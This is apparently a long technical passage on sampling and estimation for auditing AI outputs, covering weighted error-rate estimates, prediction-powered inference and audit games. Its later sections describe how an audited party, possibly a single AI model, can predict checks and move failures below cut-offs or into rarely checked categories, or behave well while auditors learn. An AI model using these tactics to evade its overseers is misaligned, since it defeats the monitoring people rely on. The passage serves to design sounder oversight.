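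None of this is enough if the system changes after checking has stopped. The company could restart checking whenever it releases a new version. Under the fixed-number formula, eight releases in a month, each followed by 125,000 outputs, require about 539 checks each, or 4,309 in total. That is twice as many as for one unchanging model, assuming nothing learned about one version carries over to the next. Restarts work for changes the company knows about. A gradual change in what users ask for would not prompt a restart, so detecting it requires checks that continue after the rule would have stopped. With 400 random checks a month, reviewers would expect about one serious failure at a rate of 0.2 percent and about 20 if the rate rose to 5 percent. They would notice an increase of that size within a week or two, but they could easily miss a rise to 0.4 percent.

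*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) gives algorithms that can be used without knowing in advance whether conditions are stable. If they are, regret, including the cost of the checks, grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of outputs, or with a power of that logarithm. If it grows with the logarithm itself, going from one million outputs to eight million adds about 15 percent. If rewards change arbitrarily, the algorithms keep buying enough checks to hold regret to the order of T^(2/3). These guarantees assume that the exact frequency of each context is known and that the changes were settled before checking began, so they don't cover someone who watches the checks and adapts to them.

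### When varied cases are enough

Deliberate exploration has drawbacks, and several theorists argue that it is often unnecessary. In a contextual problem, cases have different features, so a greedy rule that chooses treatment 1 for one patient may choose treatment 2 for another and learn about both without deliberate exploration. Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options and rewards that are a weighted sum of the features, the greedy rule does as well as the best algorithms, up to a constant factor, if the contexts are varied enough. Specifically, the contexts on each side of any dividing line through the origin must still vary in every direction, so that each option receives a varied set of cases whatever the rule's current estimates are.

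This seems to describe many real datasets. Bastani and colleagues cite a study of 524 public datasets in which the greedy rule beats a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that in linear problems even slight random changes to a worst-case example are enough to make the greedy rule work, and that industrial users often find exploration expensive and of little benefit. Slivkins and colleagues are more cautious. In their analysis, the greedy rule seems to succeed only when contexts are varied and a simple formula links features to rewards. If the link can be any smooth function, so that a result is informative only about similar cases, the greedy rule fails in almost all instances.

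The second condition is the doubtful one for AI oversight. If medical errors and coding errors share warning signs, reviewers who check code will learn something about medical answers. But a new type of failure may share no features with the old ones, and then variety among the checked outputs does not help. The theorem also assumes that every case produces a result for the option chosen. A team that reads 4,000 outputs in a million gets no result from the other 99.6 percent, and a greedy rule picks the 4,000 that already look most suspicious.

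Bastani and colleagues also propose a compromise called Greedy-First. It starts without exploration and uses the observed contexts and rewards to test whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If the cases for any option are not varied enough, the algorithm switches to a standard method that explores. In simulations, it did better than methods that explore from the start, including when the contexts were not varied enough for the greedy rule alone. A review team could run a similar test by looking at how varied the checked outputs in each category are before deciding how much of its budget to use for exploration.

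## Estimating error rates from a targeted sample

However a company chooses which outputs to check, someone will eventually use the results to estimate how often the system fails. If reviewers checked mainly suspicious outputs, the error rate in their sample will be far higher than the system's overall error rate.

Suppose a company has a batch of 10,000 outputs, of which an automatic filter has flagged 1,000. Errors occur in 30 percent of the flagged outputs and 1 percent of the other 9,000. The batch therefore contains 300 + 90 = 390 errors, a true rate of 3.9 percent, which the company does not know. Its reviewers can check 500 outputs. To catch errors, they check 400 flagged outputs and 100 unflagged ones, drawn at random within each group. On average they find 120 errors in the first group and one in the second. The raw error rate in the sample is 121 in 500, or 24 percent, about six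 times the true rate.

### Weighting by selection probability

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this. Each flagged output had a 40 percent chance of selection, so each one checked counts as 2.5 outputs. Each unflagged output had a 100 in 9,000 chance, so each one checked counts as 90. The weighted error count is 120 × 2.5 + 1 × 90 = 390, which is the right total.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Let yᵢ be 1 if output i is an error and 0 otherwise, πᵢ its selection probability, and ξᵢ 1 if reviewers check it and 0 if they don't. With N outputs,

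estimated rate = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ

Since ξᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, each term averages to yᵢ over repeated samples. The estimate is therefore right on average for any probabilities, provided none is zero.

Any single estimate can still be some way off. If W is a group's share of all outputs, p its error rate and n the number of checks it gets, the group contributes W² · p(1 − p) / n to the variance of the estimate. (This leaves out a small correction for sampling from a finite batch.) Here

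0.1² × 0.21 / 400 + 0.9² × 0.0099 / 100 = 0.0000053 + 0.0000802

and the square root gives a standard error of 0.92 percentage points. A plain random sample of 500 would have a standard error of 0.87 points. The targeted sample is slightly worse for estimation, though it catches 121 errors instead of about 20.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 unflagged checks. Each error found there adds 0.9 points to the estimate, but 37 percent of the time the reviewers will find none, and the estimate will be about 3.0 percent. Because a group with no observed errors appears to have no variation, the usual formula then gives a standard error of only 0.23 points. The resulting 95 percent range, roughly 2.6 to 3.4 percent, misses the true rate. Zero errors in 100 checks is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent, or 270 errors among the unflagged outputs.

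### Outputs with no chance of selection

Weighting fails if the reviewers spend all 500 checks on flagged outputs. Each checked output then counts as two, and the estimate averages 3.0 percent. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives the size of the bias for weighted estimators of this kind. Here the estimate is too low by the number of errors among the outputs that could not be selected, divided by N, or 90/10,000 = 0.9 points. Checking more flagged outputs does not reduce this bias. Even if reviewers read all 1,000, which would eliminate sampling error, the estimate would still be 0.9 points too low. They would also see the same data if the unflagged outputs had an error rate of 10 percent and the true overall rate were 12 percent.

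To fix this, Farquhar and colleagues suggest making a share of the picks at random, as epsilon-greedy does. Every output then has some chance of selection, which Adaptive Bin Sampling, a method for choosing tax audits, also requires. In the example, choosing 10 percent of the checks at random makes the estimate valid but imprecise. About 45 of the 50 random checks go to unflagged outputs, and the standard error is around 1.35 points.

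### Dividing the checks between groups

The variance formula also shows how to divide the checks if the aim is the best estimate. One more check in a group reduces the variance by about W² · p(1 − p) / n². With 400 flagged and 100 unflagged checks, an extra unflagged check reduces it 61 times as much as an extra flagged one. Moving checks from the first group to the second keeps helping until the two reductions are equal, which happens when

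n is proportional to W · √(p(1 − p))

This is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. A group gets more checks if it is larger or if its results vary more. Multiplying each group's share of outputs by its standard deviation gives 0.1 × 0.458 = 0.046 for flagged outputs and 0.9 × 0.0995 = 0.090 for unflagged outputs, so 169 of the 500 checks go to flagged outputs and 331 to unflagged ones.

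| Flagged checks | Unflagged checks | Errors caught, on average | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0 | 150 | no valid estimate |
| 400 | 100 | 121 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 200 | 92 | 0.69 |
| 169 | 331 | 54 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 450 | 20 | 0.77 |

Neyman allocation lowers the standard error from 0.92 to 0.61 points but catches fewer than half as many errors. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size, as in the last row, is worse than Neyman allocation on both measures. The sensible choices lie between the second and fourth rows. Reducing the flagged checks from 400 to 300 gives most of the possible gain in precision with less than half of the loss in errors caught.

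Neyman's rule uses error rates that the company doesn't know in advance, but rough guesses are good enough. If the company guessed an error rate of 0.25 percent for unflagged outputs, a quarter of the true figure, it would choose 252 and 248 checks, and the standard error would be 0.64 points instead of 0.61. The company should not guess zero for a group, because the rule would then assign that group no checks.

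### When results steer the sampling

So far the company has fixed the number of checks in each category beforehand. Bandit rules change the numbers as results come in, and this biases the recorded error rate even within a single category. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that under the standard rules every category's recorded error rate is too low in expectation.

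The smallest case has three checks. Reviewers check one flagged and one unflagged output, and the third check goes to the group with the higher error rate so far, or to the flagged group in a tie. Usually the unflagged output is fine. Its group then gets no further check, and its recorded rate stays at 0. Occasionally the unflagged output is an error and the flagged one is not. The third check then goes to another unflagged output, which is almost certainly fine, and the recorded rate drops from 100 to 50 percent. More checks dilute a record that is too high, while a record that is too low tends to stay as it is. Nie and colleagues' formula for this case gives a bias of

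−½ · p_U (1 − p_U)(1 − p_F)

where p_U and p_F are the true rates for unflagged and flagged outputs. With rates of 1 and 30 percent, the recorded rate for unflagged outputs averages 0.65 percent, about a third too low.

The proof needs two conditions. A category must be at least as likely to get the next check when its record is higher, other things being equal, and the results of a category that is not chosen must not affect the choice among the others. Greedy selection, epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a refined version of UCB meet both. The bias disappears only if the number of checks a category gets does not depend on its own results. This is consistent with the familiar warning that the category with the worst record in any one month probably looks worse than it is. That category is at the top partly by chance, and chance raises the records of different categories in different months.

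Nie and colleagues simulated two options with eight samples and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, and found a bias between −0.25 and −0.29, depending on the sampling rule. The bias becomes negligible over long runs under epsilon-greedy, but it was still −0.2 after 1,000 samples under the greedy rule, which can permanently stop sampling an option.

They compared three corrections. The simplest takes a second sample each time and uses only the second samples for the estimate. This removes the bias but discards half the data, and under epsilon-greedy it increased the mean squared error by 23 to 35 percent. Weighting by selection probability also removes the bias, but it multiplied the mean squared error by 2.4 to 4. With five options and ε = 0.1, an option the rule no longer favours has a selection probability of 2 percent, so a single result gets a weight of 50. The third method models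 how the rule would have behaved under different true averages. It removed most of the bias and usually reduced the mean squared error, by up to 60 percent in these short runs. It requires the analyst to know the exact selection rule and add random noise to its choices while collecting the data.

### Training on a targeted sample

The same 500 checks could also be used to train an automatic classifier. Training minimises the average loss on the labelled examples, and four-fifths of those examples come from the flagged tenth of the outputs. A simple model that cannot fit both groups well will therefore fit the flagged group at the expense of the much larger unflagged one. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images and found that only two mentioned this bias and neither corrected it.

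They derive weights that do correct it when a learner picks items one at a time without repeats. If the learner will label M of N items, and the m-th item it picked had probability q of being the next choice, the item's weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1)

If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If a rule instead sends each check to a flagged output with probability 0.8, the first item it picks gets a weight of about 0.17 when flagged and 4.3 when not.

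With linear regression, the weights led to better models. With neural networks, they removed the bias in the estimated loss, as intended, but the trained networks were usually slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues think two errors had been cancelling out: active learning picks difficult items, which makes the loss look too high, while a flexible network fits its training data too closely, which makes the loss look too low. They recommend using the weights when the model is simple, and nearly always when evaluating a finished model, since evaluation involves no overfitting that could offset the bias.

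### Correcting an AI grader with human labels

A company that can afford 500 human checks can often afford to have an AI system grade all 10,000 outputs. The average AI grade is precise but may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small random sample of human labels to measure the AI's average error and subtract it. If f is the AI's grade and y the human one,

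estimate = (average f over all outputs) − (average of f − y over the checked outputs)

Suppose a grader checks 10,000 outputs and disagrees with the human reviewers on 2 percent of them, with 120 false alarms and 80 missed errors. It reports 430 errors, or 4.3 percent. Human labels on a random sample show, on average, that this rate is 0.4 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 3.9 percent. The standard error depends on how much the difference between the grader's label and the human label, f − y, varies, rather than on how much y varies. With 500 human labels it is 0.63 points, about what 940 random checks would give without the grader. The method needs no assumption about how the grader works.

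A worse grader makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone. If the original filter serves as the grader and every output it flags counts as an error, it produces 700 false alarms and 90 misses. The corrected estimate is still right on average (10 − 6.1 = 3.9 percent), but its standard error rises to 1.2 points, compared with 0.87 for a random sample with no grader. As a rough rule, the plain method helps only if the grader disagrees with people less often than the outputs are wrong. For failures that occur in 0.2 percent of outputs, the grader must agree with people more than 99.8 percent of the time, and false alarms alone can prevent that.

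*PPI++* (2023) deals with the problem by giving the AI grades a weight λ, estimated from the data:

estimate = (average y over checked outputs) + λ · (average f over all outputs − average f over checked outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and with λ = 0 the AI is not used. For the filter, the best value of λ is 0.29, the difference between the error rates of the two groups, and it gives a standard error of 0.77 points. This is the same as in the last row of the table, because both methods use a proportional sample and the same information about which outputs the filter flagged.

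*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for averages, the original PPI formula is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that *PPI++* matches their "generalised regression" estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the first connection. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), survey statisticians mostly studied averages and totals. The newer work extends the idea to regression coefficients and other quantities. Mozer argues that researchers in the newer field can still learn from survey statistics, including how best to allocate a sample.

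### Sampling where the AI is unsure

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form draws the human checks uniformly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose them according to how unsure the AI is, and put the selection probabilities into the estimate:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) · ξᵢ / πᵢ ]

Every output contributes its AI grade. A checked output also contributes the AI's error on it, weighted by one over its selection probability. The estimate is right on average however bad the AI is, as long as every output has some chance of selection. The variance is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to the AI's expected error on outputs like i, or more exactly to

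√( E[(y − f)² | features of i] )

This is Neyman's rule again, with the AI's prediction errors in place of the variation in y. If the AI predicts a 30 percent chance of error for every flagged output and 1 percent for every unflagged one, the best selection probabilities are 16.9 and 3.7 percent, which gives 169 checks of flagged outputs and 331 of unflagged ones.

The AI's true expected error is unknown, so Zrnic and Candès use a proxy. For yes-or-no questions, the proxy is how close the predicted probability is to 50 percent. For numerical questions, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They tested the method by hiding the answers in existing datasets. It needed about 25 percent fewer survey responses than uniform sampling with the same AI predictions to estimate approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. The reduction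 was 20 to 25 percent in a study of protein structure and more than 60 percent when estimating how income varies with age in census data. The intervals contained the true value about as often as intended.

The danger is that the AI may be confident about an output and wrong. Its confidence may give that output only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. If a reviewer does check it and finds the error, that one check adds 10 percentage points to the batch's estimated error rate. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling. With an even mix and a budget of 500, the output's chance of selection rises to about 2.5 percent, and finding the same error adds only 0.4 percentage points. The AI also has to be reasonably good to begin with. When they trained the model on just ten survey responses and never updated it, targeted sampling could do worse than uniform sampling. When they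 updated the model after every 100 responses, targeted sampling gave a saving of around 30 percent.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to choose how much to mix uniform and targeted sampling. They estimate the size of the AI's errors, allow for some inaccuracy in those estimates, and pick the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance. They tested the method on three text-labelling tasks, including one that measured how common misinformation is in news headlines, using GPT-4o's stated confidence in its own answers. Sampling directly by those scores often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The mixed rule was essentially never worse than either uniform or purely targeted sampling, and was sometimes much better than both. However, the user must set how far to distrust the error estimates, and a bad choice puts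 the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also address the fragility of targeted sampling, by learning a smooth relationship between the AI's uncertainty score and the selection probability.

### Learning where human labels are needed

A company often wants a separate estimate for each of many tasks, such as an error rate for every type of request, but does not know which tasks the AI grader is reliable on. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) combines most of the ideas above into a policy for this problem that learns the grader's reliability as it uses the budget.

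They define a task's difficulty A as the variation in human labels that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions f:

A = the smallest value of Var(y − λf), for λ between 0 and 1

A task is easy if people's labels hardly vary or if the AI tracks them closely. With n labels and plenty of AI predictions, the *PPI++* estimate for the task has variance A/n. If task q has importance w_q and each label costs c_q, the aim is to minimise the sum of w_q · A_q / n_q within the budget. The solution is a square-root rule:

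n_q is proportional to √(w_q · A_q / c_q)

A task that is four times as difficult gets twice as many labels, and one whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many.

Since the difficulties are unknown, the policy begins with a few labels for every task and then buys one label at a time. At each step it calculates

w_q · (√Â_q + ρ_q)² / (c_q · n_q²)

where Â_q is the current estimate of difficulty and ρ_q a margin that shrinks as the task gets more labels. Without the margin, this would be the estimated reduction in error per unit of cost from one more label. The next label goes to the task with the highest value, and the policy then updates that task's λ and Â. For example, if two tasks have difficulties 4 and 1, equal costs and importance, and ten labels each, the values without margins are 0.04 and 0.01, and the harder task gets the next label. As in UCB, the margin protects a task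 whose first few labels were misleading.

Ye and colleagues prove that the policy's *allocation regret*, the amount by which the sum of w_q · A_q / n_q exceeds its minimum, is of order ln B / B², where B is the budget. The value under the best allocation itself shrinks only as 1/B. The regret is so small because the optimum is flat, as in the flagged example. Each task's label count misses its target by at most the order of √(B ln B), and near the optimum the loss grows with the square of that miss, B ln B, multiplied by a curvature of order 1/B³. The theorem covers the division of labels, not the accuracy of the resulting estimates. It also does not cover the version of the policy used in the experiments, which has a smaller, tuned margin.

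In simulations with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, the policy came within 3.4 percent of the best possible value of the sum, compared with 6.9 percent for a Thompson sampling version, 9.0 percent for epsilon-greedy and 36.4 percent for uniform allocation. It matched the actual estimation error of uniform allocation with 17.9 to 22.7 percent fewer labels.

For a test on real data, they used 68 multiple-choice questions from a survey. GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each respondent's answers from a profile of that person. They resampled the responses 500 times. The table shows the squared error, summed over the questions and multiplied by 100.

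| Labels | Difficulties known | Ye and colleagues' policy | Uniform, with AI predictions | Uniform, human labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 45.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 2,000 | 22.9 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| 3,000 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| 4,000 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 12.8 |

From 2,000 labels upwards, the policy needed 2.5 to 4.5 percent fewer labels than uniform allocation with the same AI predictions. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, uniform allocation was more accurate.

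### Why the gain on real data was small

Uniform allocation was close to the best possible. Under it, the sum was only about 10 percent above the minimum, so even a policy that knew every difficulty in advance could save no more than about 9 percent of the labels. In the flagged example, by contrast, Neyman allocation needs 39 percent fewer checks than proportional allocation for the same precision. The possible saving was smaller for the survey questions because the optimal number of labels grows only with the square root of difficulty. Difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, a tenfold range that calls for only a threefold range of labels, and most questions were well inside that range.

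The AI predictions did not help much either. For 21 of the 68 questions, the model predicted the same answer for every respondent, and for another five its predictions were negatively correlated with people's answers, so the best weight on them was zero. Part of the remaining difficulty was noise that no model could remove. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's predictions scored 0.757 against people's answers, and the same people's answers from an earlier wave of the survey scored only 0.817.

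The policy also lost accuracy because it used the same labels to choose where to sample and to calculate the estimates, a problem related to the bias that Nie and colleagues describe. Most of the loss came from the 25 questions with two possible answers. If the first few people to answer such a question happen to agree, the estimated variation is low, and the policy collects few more labels while the estimate is still wrong. When Ye and colleagues kept the number of labels for each question but drew new labels, most of the excess error disappeared. A larger margin for uncertainty also reduced the error, as did pulling extreme estimates of variation towards more typical values.

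Checking for rare errors is an extreme case of a question with two answers. The experiments began with three labels per question. If 1 percent of unflagged outputs contain errors, three checks will find none 97 percent of the time. The estimated difficulty would then be zero, and the policy would send reviewers back only because of the margin. It might therefore need many more initial labels, or a minimum number of checks for every category, before it could be relied on to estimate the rate of serious failures.

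The gains were larger when Ye and colleagues made the tasks more unequal. The policy's error was up to 15 percent lower than that of uniform allocation when the survey questions varied in importance, and up to 40 percent lower when they varied in importance, cost and difficulty. Ye and colleagues invented the importance weights and costs because the survey didn't include any. When they made the questions equally difficult, uniform allocation was more accurate than the policy.

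## What theory says when the audited party can predict the audit

If the people or systems producing the outputs can predict the checks, their error rates depend on the allocation policy. The methods described so far do not account for this dependence.

Suppose the company checks every output above a certain risk score, and a contractor who writes some of the outputs learns roughly where the cut-off is. Outputs just below the cut-off are never checked, so violations will tend to collect there, and lowering the cut-off only moves them.

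Hospitals face this problem with patient records. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open records about 1.8 million times on a workday. According to Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, this sets off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers can investigate. If the officers always checked the types of alert in order of how much harm a violation would do, a would-be violator could predict the order and choose a violation they seldom reach. Yan and colleagues draw the order at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, and cap the budget for each type so that one common type cannot use up the whole budget. In a small synthetic case with four alert types, about 19 alerts and a budget of ten checks, the best policy randomized among four orders and allowed at most three checks of each type.

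### The audit game

The general model comes from Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*. An auditor has several targets and can check only one. It commits to a probability pᵢ of checking each target i, and to a fine x for anyone it catches. The opponent observes both and then attacks whichever target pays best. If an attack on target i is worth uᵢ when nobody checks and nothing when somebody does, its average value is

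(1 − pᵢ) · uᵢ − pᵢ · x

For example, suppose a violation is worth 6 in code and 3 in summaries, and there is no fine for being caught. If the auditor always checks code, the opponent attacks the summaries and gets 3. If the auditor tosses a coin, the opponent attacks the code and gets 3 on average, so a fixed priority is no better than a coin toss. Checking code at random two-thirds of the time is better than both, because either attack is worth 2 on average.

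A large enough fine can remove the attacker's profit altogether. An attack on target i is no longer profitable when the audit probability pᵢ reaches uᵢ / (uᵢ + x). With a fine of 4.3, the auditor needs probabilities of 58 percent for code and 41 percent for summaries, which add up to just under one check. With a fine below about 4.2, the required probabilities add up to more than one check, and the auditor can only limit the damage.

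In Blocki and colleagues' model, punishment also harms the auditor, since a hospital that fines its staff heavily may create a fearful and less productive workplace. The auditor therefore has to choose the fine and the inspection probabilities together. This is hard because the auditor's payoff can rise and fall several times as the fine increases, so a simple search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Their algorithm can find, in a reasonable time, a combination as close to the best as the auditor wants. A sequel, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), allows for several auditors who can each check only some targets, such as managers who review only their own staff, and for a different fine on each target.

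### Why the auditor should announce the policy

*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) uses a speeding example to show the advantage of telling an opponent how often you check. Each day the police choose high or low inspection and drivers choose whether to speed.

| | Drivers speed | Drivers obey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High inspection | police 0.19, drivers 0 | police 0.7, drivers 0.8 |
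| Low inspection | police 0.2, drivers 1 | police 1, drivers 0.8 |

Whatever the drivers do, low inspection is better for the police that day. Police who decide day by day will always choose low inspection, so drivers will speed and the police will get 0.2. If the police instead commit publicly to high inspection on a random 20 percent of days, speeding is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to a driver, the same as obeying. A slightly higher rate would make obeying strictly better. If drivers obey at the 20 percent rate, the police get 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94.

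The auditor has to keep the draw secret, but not the probabilities. Blocki and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a good algorithm remains secure when everyone knows it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, similarly conclude that hiding the audit rate never buys more deterrence for the same money in a one-shot model where nobody overestimates the rate. People respond to the rate they believe in, so if they underestimate it, the auditor pays for checks that deter nobody. A company whose contractors greatly overestimate how often it checks would gain from hiding the rate, though perhaps only until the contractors compare their experiences.

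Announcing a rate is easier than keeping to it. Once drivers obey, every day of high inspection costs the police 0.3 and catches no one, so there is constant pressure to skip it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, work out what happens when an auditor has made no commitment and checks only when it pays. If false alarms carry no extra cost, the two sides balance at

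audit rate = gain from misbehaving / penalty

share misbehaving = cost of an audit / value of a catch

The penalty does not appear in the second formula, so if an audit costs 1 and a catch is worth 10, one output in ten is bad whatever the penalty. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate but does not change the share of bad outputs. Learning systems need not settle at this balance, but the formulas show why a harsh penalty can't replace a commitment to keep checking.

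### How much checking deters

The speeding example is one case of a general condition. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves. In one of their examples, someone with a low entitlement gets 1 for an honest report and 2 for a false one, and loses 4 if an audit exposes the lie. With audit probability p, lying earns 2 − 4p on average. Honesty is at least as good when 2 − 4p ≤ 1, or p ≥ 25 percent. In general,

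p ≥ (payment for lying − payment for honesty) / penalty

At an audit rate of exactly 25 percent, people are indifferent. Das and colleagues assume that when several patterns of behaviour are consistent with everyone's interests, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the auditor. In their example, half of the population has the low entitlement and an audit costs 1. The auditor's payoff is 0.25 at exactly 25 percent, jumps to almost 1.875 just above it, and is still 1.85 at 30 percent. Auditing slightly too little lowers the payoff much more than auditing slightly too much, so an auditor who is unsure of the gain or the penalty should aim somewhat above the estimated threshold.

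The condition assumes that an audit always exposes a lie. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of the violations they look at, the expected penalty is multiplied by d, and the required audit rate becomes gain / (d × penalty). The table gives the rate for a gain of 1.

| Penalty | Reviewers notice all violations | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5% | 12.5% |
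| 10 | 10% | 12.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 31% | 50% | impossible |
| 2 | 50% | 63% | 100% | impossible |
| 1 | 100% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

With a penalty of 2, a person who is caught only loses the payment, and even perfect reviewers would have to check half of all claims to deter violations. The company in the running example can check 0.4 percent of its outputs. If it spreads the checks evenly, they deter violations only when the penalty is at least 250 times the gain, or 500 times if reviewers miss half of the violations. If it assigns only 10 percent of its checks at random, each output has a 0.04 percent chance of a random check. Those checks would need a penalty of 2,500 times the gain to deter violations on their own, so they rarely will.

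A higher penalty can deter cheating with fewer audits, but it also falls on innocent people whom reviewers wrongly accuse. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that once the audit rate is high enough to deter cheating, further audits only add false accusations. They also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations will choose the harshest penalty allowed and very few audits, whereas a planner who counts that harm will choose milder penalties and more audits. In their main example, the planner's best response to a greater temptation to cheat is to audit more and keep the penalty the same.

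### Closing one route at a time

The condition is harder to meet when people can cheat in several ways. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's examples, a loan applicant can qualify honestly at a cost of 0.6, fake an income at a cost of 0.3, or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs 2. An audit rate of (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 20 percent removes the advantage of faking assets, and a rate of (0.6 − 0.3)/2 = 15 percent removes the advantage of faking income.

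Suppose the lender audits 20 percent of asset statements and 5 percent of incomes. The applicant fakes the income, at an expected cost of 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4, so the asset audits have not deterred the fraud. Audits deter this applicant only when they make both routes unprofitable. With a fixed number of audits and many overlapping routes, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The deterrence problem becomes tractable if the lender can buy as many audits as it likes at a fixed price.

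Developers can use gaps between audits too. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an outside audit service that publishes statistics about an AI system, adding noise to protect the individuals in the data. The noise and limited capacity for follow-up leave some kinds of failure less exposed than others, and a strategic developer can shift failures towards those kinds.

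### Who lies under the best policy

Das and colleagues show that the pattern of lies the auditor has to predict is simple, even with many possible reports. Let û be the most that any false report earns on average. Everyone whose honest payment is above û tells the truth, and everyone whose honest payment is below û chooses one of the false reports that earn û.

Suppose three groups receive payments of 1, 2 and 3 when they report honestly. The penalty is 3.5 for falsely claiming the middle payment and 4.5 for falsely claiming the top one. To keep everyone honest, the auditor must hold û just below 1, which requires auditing just over (2 − 1)/3.5 = 29 percent of middle claims and (3 − 1)/4.5 = 44 percent of top claims. The auditor never checks claims to the lowest payment, because nobody gains by making them falsely. If the auditor lets û rise to just under 2, the lowest group will lie, but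 the middle group stays honest and the audit rates fall to almost zero and 22 percent. When audits are expensive, this second policy can be better, so an optimal policy may allow some cheating.

This structure makes the computation quick. The auditor needs to consider only which group is the lowest honest one and which false report the liars choose. For each such pair, the auditor's payoff is linear in û, so testing the two ends of its range is enough. With m groups there are about m² candidates, and the algorithm takes time proportional to m². It finds a policy as close to the best as desired, but an exact optimum may not exist because, as in the 25 percent example, the auditor can always move the rate a little closer to the threshold.

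### Do adaptive audits help?

Das and colleagues also consider an adaptive auditor, who sees the whole batch of reports before setting the audit rates. Such an auditor could announce, for instance, that a suspicious number of top claims will trigger more audits. Das and colleagues prove that this flexibility brings no gain when each audit has a fixed price, because people care only about the rates they end up facing, and the auditor could have announced those rates at the start. The theorem does not cover auditors who learn from earlier catches.

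The proof assumes that the ratio of penalty to payment does not rise as the payment grows, which seems a mild condition. For payments of 1 and 2, penalties of 3 and 4 meet it, but penalties of 3 and 10 do not. Any penalty equal to a multiple of the payment plus a fixed charge also meets it.

A more doubtful assumption is that each agent is too small to affect the distribution of reports. This is reasonable for a benefits agency with a million claimants, but much less so for a company with three large contractors, or for one AI model that writes every output, because a change in that model's behaviour shifts the whole distribution. The auditor could see the shift and might gain by reacting to it. Das and colleagues leave open the case of finitely many agents and the case of audits that make mistakes.

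A fixed budget causes a different difficulty, because the audit rate falls as the number of claims to check rises. Suppose 1,000 people can claim either 1 or 2, half of them are entitled to 2, the penalty is 4, and the auditor can make 200 checks. If everyone is honest, there are 500 high claims and the audit rate is 40 percent, which is enough to keep people honest. If everyone claims 2, the rate is 20 percent and lying becomes worthwhile, so this situation also sustains itself. Das and colleagues prove that no policy can rule out the second outcome unless the budget covers more than 25 percent of the population, here 250 checks. For the same reason, a review team whose caseload suddenly grows may stop deterring false claims, even if its checks have worked for years.

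### Learning from past catches

An auditor who doesn't know the gains and temptations can be misled by using past catches to learn where to look, because the opponent produces that evidence. Someone who supplies two categories of output can accept being caught at something minor in one if that draws checks away from something more valuable in the other. Behaving well while the auditor is still learning has a similar effect.

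Rules without randomness are the easiest to exploit. Anyone who knows the record can work out which category UCB will check next. Suppose there are three categories and the opponent commits one violation per round, always in a category the rule is about to skip. After 4,000 rounds the auditor has caught nothing. Some category contains at least a third of the violations, so checking it every time would have caught at least 1,334. The regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) states more generally that a learner facing an adversary who reacts to earlier choices has to randomise to keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

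The standard method for adversarial bandits is EXP3, which makes no assumption that fault rates stay fixed. It keeps a running loss L for every option and chooses option k with probability proportional to

e^(−η · Lₖ)

where η is a small learning rate. After each check it adds to the chosen option's total the observed loss divided by the probability of having chosen that option. This inverse-probability weighting stops rarely checked options from looking good merely because they have had few chances to lose.

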